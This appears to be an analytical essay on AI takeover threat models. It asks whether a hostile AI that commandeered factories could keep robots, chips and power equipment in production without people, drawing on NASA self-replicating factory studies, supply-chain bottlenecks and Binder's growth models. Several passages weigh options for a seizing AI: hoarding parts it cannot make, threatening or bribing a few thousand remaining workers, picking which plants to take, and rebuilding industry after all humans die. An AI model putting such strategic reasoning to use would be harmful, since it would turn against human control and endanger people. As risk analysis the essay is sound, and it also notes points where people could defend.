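| General-purpose robots | Hours to a day | 1 to 12 months | Batteries, falls and overheated joints |
| Data centres | Weeks to months | 3 to 6 years | Cooling |
| Electricity grids | Days to weeks | 1 to 5 years | Storm damage and fuel |

The estimates for general-purpose robots are the least certain, because hardly any have worked long enough for anyone to know how they wear. The assumption about electricity matters most, because if the grid failed after a week, most of the longer times in the first column would shrink to about a week, although batteries and generators would keep some machines running for a while.

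## Whether commandeered factories could make robots, chips and power equipment unaided

Even with willing repair crews, most commandeered production lines would wear out within a few years if nobody supplied new parts. To keep them running longer, an AI would need a high degree of closure, meaning that its factories could together make most of their own parts and machines.

### A factory that copies itself

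Engineers developed the idea of closure largely for use on the Moon. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells there, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it also made more machinery. NASA paid for a ten-week study the next summer. The study's organisers meant to avoid fully self-replicating factories as too controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted on including them. Four participants broke away to design one, but NASA's next leadership chose not to fund it.

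*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to process and assemble everything it consists of, generate its own power, and control the whole operation. A capable AI might supply the control, so commandeered factories would mostly fall short on matter and energy. Designers also have to ask whether the factory can make each part at all, in sufficient quantity, and fast enough.

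*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure covers every tool that makes the parts as well as the parts. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore and coal from Ford's own mines and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making cars. But a plant that makes every part of a car may still need outside suppliers for its presses, lathes and furnaces.

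Filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a grinding machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that aren't yet on the list. The full list then has

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*)

kinds of part. With 1,000 kinds at the start, the list grows to 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and to 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, it never ends. The NASA team was confident that it does end, because the world's industry makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and the team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

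### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people need but their bodies can't make. These parts are typically light and hard to produce, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Supplying those last few per cent takes much more raw material. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. Getting 90% of the necessary chemical elements took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Getting all of them took 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The team concluded that it might be better to stop at 90 or 95% and ship the rest from Earth.

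A lunar base with 96% closure would be a great success, because it would need only a twenty-fifth as much freight. An AI that had turned on its suppliers would be much worse off with the same closure, because an unfinished robot does no work. Factories that could make all but 100 of the roughly 10,000 parts in Tesla's humanoid would have 99% closure by number of parts, but they would finish no robots once the other 100 ran out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that surplus steel can't replace missing actuators, battery cells or electronics, and that robots could install equipment long before they could make its active components.

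An AI could prepare by hoarding the parts it couldn't make. If each robot needed 200 grams of such chips and sensors, the supply for a million robots would weigh 200 tonnes, about eight lorry loads. But a stock that would last ten years at the present rate of production would last only three if production doubled every year.

### Three supply chains

People are still needed to make robots, advanced chips and large power transformers. An AI would need robots to do physical work, chips to run on, and transformers to supply both with electricity. The waiting times in the table are typical of 2025.

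| | Robot | Advanced chip | Large power transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main raw materials | Iron ore, copper, lithium, rare earths | Quartz, metals, very pure gases and chemicals | Iron ore, silicon, copper, wood pulp, oil |
| Most automated stage | Machining, circuit boards | Moving and processing wafers | Rolling the core steel |
| Work people still do | Laying cables, final assembly, testing | Installing, adjusting and repairing machines | Winding coils, fitting insulation, transport, installation |
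| Narrowest point | Magnets and reducers | Lithography machines | Core steel and skilled winders |
| Wait for a new order | Weeks to months for an ordinary arm | A year or more for a lithography machine | Two to four years |

The metals in a robot come from several mines, some of which already use driverless trucks, but people still maintain the trucks, set explosives and clear blockages. Steel mills and machine shops need relatively few workers to turn the metal into frames, shafts and gears. The motors need strong magnets, and China makes about 90% of rare-earth magnets. Those that must work at high temperatures also contain a little dysprosium, which comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's work on automated growth, estimates that getting much more dysprosium would mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in rare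 earths. An AI could use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so its motors would be bulkier. People also route the cables and assemble most humanoids, and reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, are in short supply.

An advanced chip begins as quartz, which refineries turn into extremely pure silicon. Other companies grow this into crystals and slice them into wafers. A wafer then spends three months or more in a chip plant, going through over a thousand steps. Overhead vehicles carry it between machines, and people hardly touch it. The plant still needs workers to constantly adjust and repair the machines, and much of what these workers know isn't written down.

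The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that print patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine has over 100,000 parts from many suppliers, and produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One German firm supplies all the mirrors, and another supplies all the lasers. An AI that controlled every chip plant in Taiwan would still depend on factories in Europe for new machines and many spare parts.

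Making chips also takes an unusual amount of equipment, with tons of it producing only ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a chip-making machine can weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so copying the equipment takes far more industry than copying the chips. An AI might settle for older chips, which several companies' machines can print. It might also draw circuits directly with electron beams, which takes much simpler machines but is far too slow for ordinary business. An AI with plenty of land and factories could make up for the slowness by building enormous numbers of these machines, but it would need a working industry to do so.

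Large transformers are also hard to make, though they look simple by comparison. Each is a steel core wrapped in copper coils inside a tank of oil, and may weigh several hundred tonnes. Few mills produce the special steel the core needs, and only one company makes it in the United States. Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular site. Skilled workers wind the coils partly by hand and pack them with paper and pressboard, and everything has to dry in an oven before anyone adds the oil. A special railway wagon or trailer then carries the transformer to the site, where a crew assembles and tests it.

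The longest queues are for gas turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones. By 2025 some buyers faced waits of five years or more. Each blade in the hottest part of the turbine may be a single metal crystal, which very few foundries can cast.

An AI would need less time than these waits suggest, because they consist largely of time spent filling other customers' orders. An AI that controlled a transformer factory could put its own order first and have its first unit in months. Building more factories would be much harder. A supply chain with only one or a few suppliers is also easier for people to defend, as well as easier for an AI to seize. Dutch soldiers could guard ASML's main site, or its staff could disable the machines there, and no other factory could take over the work.

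### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder's calculation starts from the whole economy and assumes that AI can already do human work. It uses tables covering 402 industries, which come from a survey of businesses that the US government repeats every five years. The most recent detailed tables are for 2017. One entry might give the value of the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables give the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

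The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Suppose that nobody consumes anything and that all industries grow at the same rate *g*. Then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is the materials and energy the industries use up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow. Von Neumann's maximum is the value of *g* at which some mix of industries, all with positive output, exactly satisfies the equation.

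The growth rate is simple to calculate for a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and requires 90 cents of installed equipment. The remaining 50 cents can buy new equipment, so the industry grows at 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 0.56 a year and doubles in about 1.2 years (ln 2 / 0.56). These inputs are invented, but they give the same rate as Binder's full calculation for the case where plants run their present hours and robots and computers replace the workers.

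*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds obstacles one at a time. The table converts its growth rates to doubling times in years. Round-the-clock running still includes stops for maintenance and tool changes, as in a wartime mobilisation, while the last column assumes none.

| Assumptions | Present hours | Round the clock | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
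| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| With part of the output going to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder therefore concludes that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Robots hardly slow growth because they are cheap relative to the value of their work. At $30,000, a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's claim that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference seems too strong, since in the technical version that rise lengthens the doubling time at present hours from 1.2 years to 2.1.

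In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. An AI aiming for rapid growth would therefore have more use for a machine-tool factory or a steel mill than for most consumer-goods plants.

The tables are much better at measuring quantities than at revealing missing parts. They record dollars and group many products into each industry, so a lithography machine counts only as a small amount of machinery. The calculation also assumes America could make everything it now imports. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because money may not be enough to expand such a complicated industry every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, and that building more plants could make up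 for long delays. But he granted that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector, and said he hadn't investigated it in detail.

### How fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought also arrive at about a year for the first doublings of the robot stock. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In the other, they imagine that humanoids able to do any physical job suddenly appear and start copying themselves. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work around the clock under expert direction, and so would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

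Like Shulman, they then allow for the new factories that a fast-growing robot population would need, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking brings it back to about a year. They reasonably put less weight on this method than on the other, since the answer changes a lot with each correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets six months from a similar estimate, but only because it leaves out the time it takes to build factories.

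More robots wouldn't necessarily make automated production more self-sufficient. A billion robots would still depend on people if they all needed gearboxes and chips from human-run plants. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes the point at which humanoids outnumber people from the point at which they make as many new humanoids as conventional industry does.

### What a hostile seizure would change

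Both estimates assume AI that can do all human work, including manual work, and no such AI exists. A much more capable AI might be able to one day, but after seizing factories it would still have to start from whatever machines it had taken, and neither estimate describes that situation.

Binder's own model of the transition shows that start could be slow. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an imaginary planner directs the entire American economy towards growth. Machinery and metals double within months, but energy takes at least two years to double however much the planner invests, and about four with realistic construction delays. Without a steady supply of new parts, most of the AI's production lines would wear out before energy had doubled.

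The model also includes a case close to commandeering, in which the planner strips homes, shops and other assets, worth about $50 trillion in total, and reuses the pieces for growth. Even if nothing went to waste, this would bring the first doubling of energy forward by at most a few months, because most of the assets are either in use for things people need or no help in building factories. The planner already uses existing steel mills and machine-tool plants, so the result doesn't show that those are less valuable. It suggests that an AI would gain little from taking over the rest of the economy as well.

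The planner also prevents people's living standards from falling and keeps trading with other countries. A hostile AI might not care about living standards, which would free some output for growth. But it would probably lose much of its trade, and hungry workers would have good reason to refuse the tasks that Binder leaves to people.

An AI would also be unlikely to capture the whole economy at once. If it held 1% of a country's industry and could double that every year, it would match the country's original industrial capacity in less than seven years. But it could double only if its share included every necessary kind of plant. Suppose that growth requires 100 kinds of plant and there are ten of each. An AI with an independent 20% chance of taking each plant would have about 1 chance in 86,000 of getting at least one of every kind. With a 50% chance per plant, it would succeed 91% of the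 time. A clever AI would choose its plants rather than rely on luck, but it would have no alternative to ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

The estimates apply much better to an AI that the owners have put in charge. Even then, they are Binder's calculations of what an automated economy could do, not forecasts. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

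### How many people AI depends on

Nobody has counted the people AI depends on, so Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess. In her debate with Lee, she called for someone to map every step of chip and power production, record which steps people do, and track the total over time.

The people needed to make robots, chips and power equipment would be hard to count because many of them, such as miners and electricians, also serve other industries. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000. Production could continue for a while without the employees who design new products or sell existing ones. But each company also depends on suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, so a total in the tens of millions is plausible.

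If the true number is 20 million, automating 99% of their work would leave 200,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave 2,000. An AI could hardly threaten or bribe 200,000 people in dozens of countries without someone raising the alarm, but it might manage to do so with 2,000, which is the danger Cotra has in mind. Each remaining worker would also be harder to replace, so a few refusals could do more damage. But refusing is dangerous for a worker the AI can watch all day, and an AI that needed only 2,000 people could pay them extremely well.

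Lee doubts that the number of people AI needs could get so low without reaching zero. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, the AI could use robots instead, even ones that broke down every week, and keep repairing them. He thinks the number might stay in the millions for a long time and then fall to zero fairly quickly. That would give people less warning than the gradual decline Cotra wants to track.

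### Restarting industry with one robot

Some people think an AI could rebuild industry from almost nothing. In one scenario, everyone has died, and an AI as clever as von Neumann survives on one chip, with a solar panel and a robot it steers remotely. It collects more chips from homes and data centres, and each one runs another copy of the AI. The robot builds a second robot from scrap. Solar panels last for decades, and chips may too if the AI keeps them cool and clean. With no people left to interfere, the AI could spend centuries rebuilding industry if it had to.

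The main objection is that robots, chips and power stations all depend on spare parts, fuel and repairs from around the world. Without these, the grid would fail within days or weeks, and most machines would then be useless. This is a good argument against takeover by an AI that runs in large data centres, but a much weaker one if the AI has its own solar panels, because it wouldn't need the grid and could keep itself running with abandoned goods for a long time.

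With today's hardware, the AI would need about nine solar panels and some batteries to power one processor of the kind AI companies use. The processor draws about 700 watts, while a 400-watt panel averages roughly 80 watts over a day and night. Whether one processor could run such a clever AI is much less certain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate that gives the processor the computing power of about four human brains, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Current leading models generally need several processors just to hold them in memory.

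Robots are the weakest part of the case that commandeered factories could work unaided. No existing robot can build another from scrap, though a much more capable AI might manage it with tools and parts made for people. Suppose a robot could build another in 500 hours on average, and lasted 1,000 hours on average before breaking beyond repair. A single robot and its descendants would still have a 50% chance of eventually dying out. Starting with ten robots would reduce that chance to about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). If building a replacement took longer on average than a robot lasted, the robots would eventually die out however many there were at first.

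The story also depends on everyone being dead, so it is poor evidence about a seizure, where survivors could smash a lone robot and its panels with a hammer. The story does challenge the view that an AI must already have a complete industry before it could risk killing everyone, because a patient AI might accept a long and uncertain recovery. But a patient AI would usually do better to keep people alive until they had built the industry for it.
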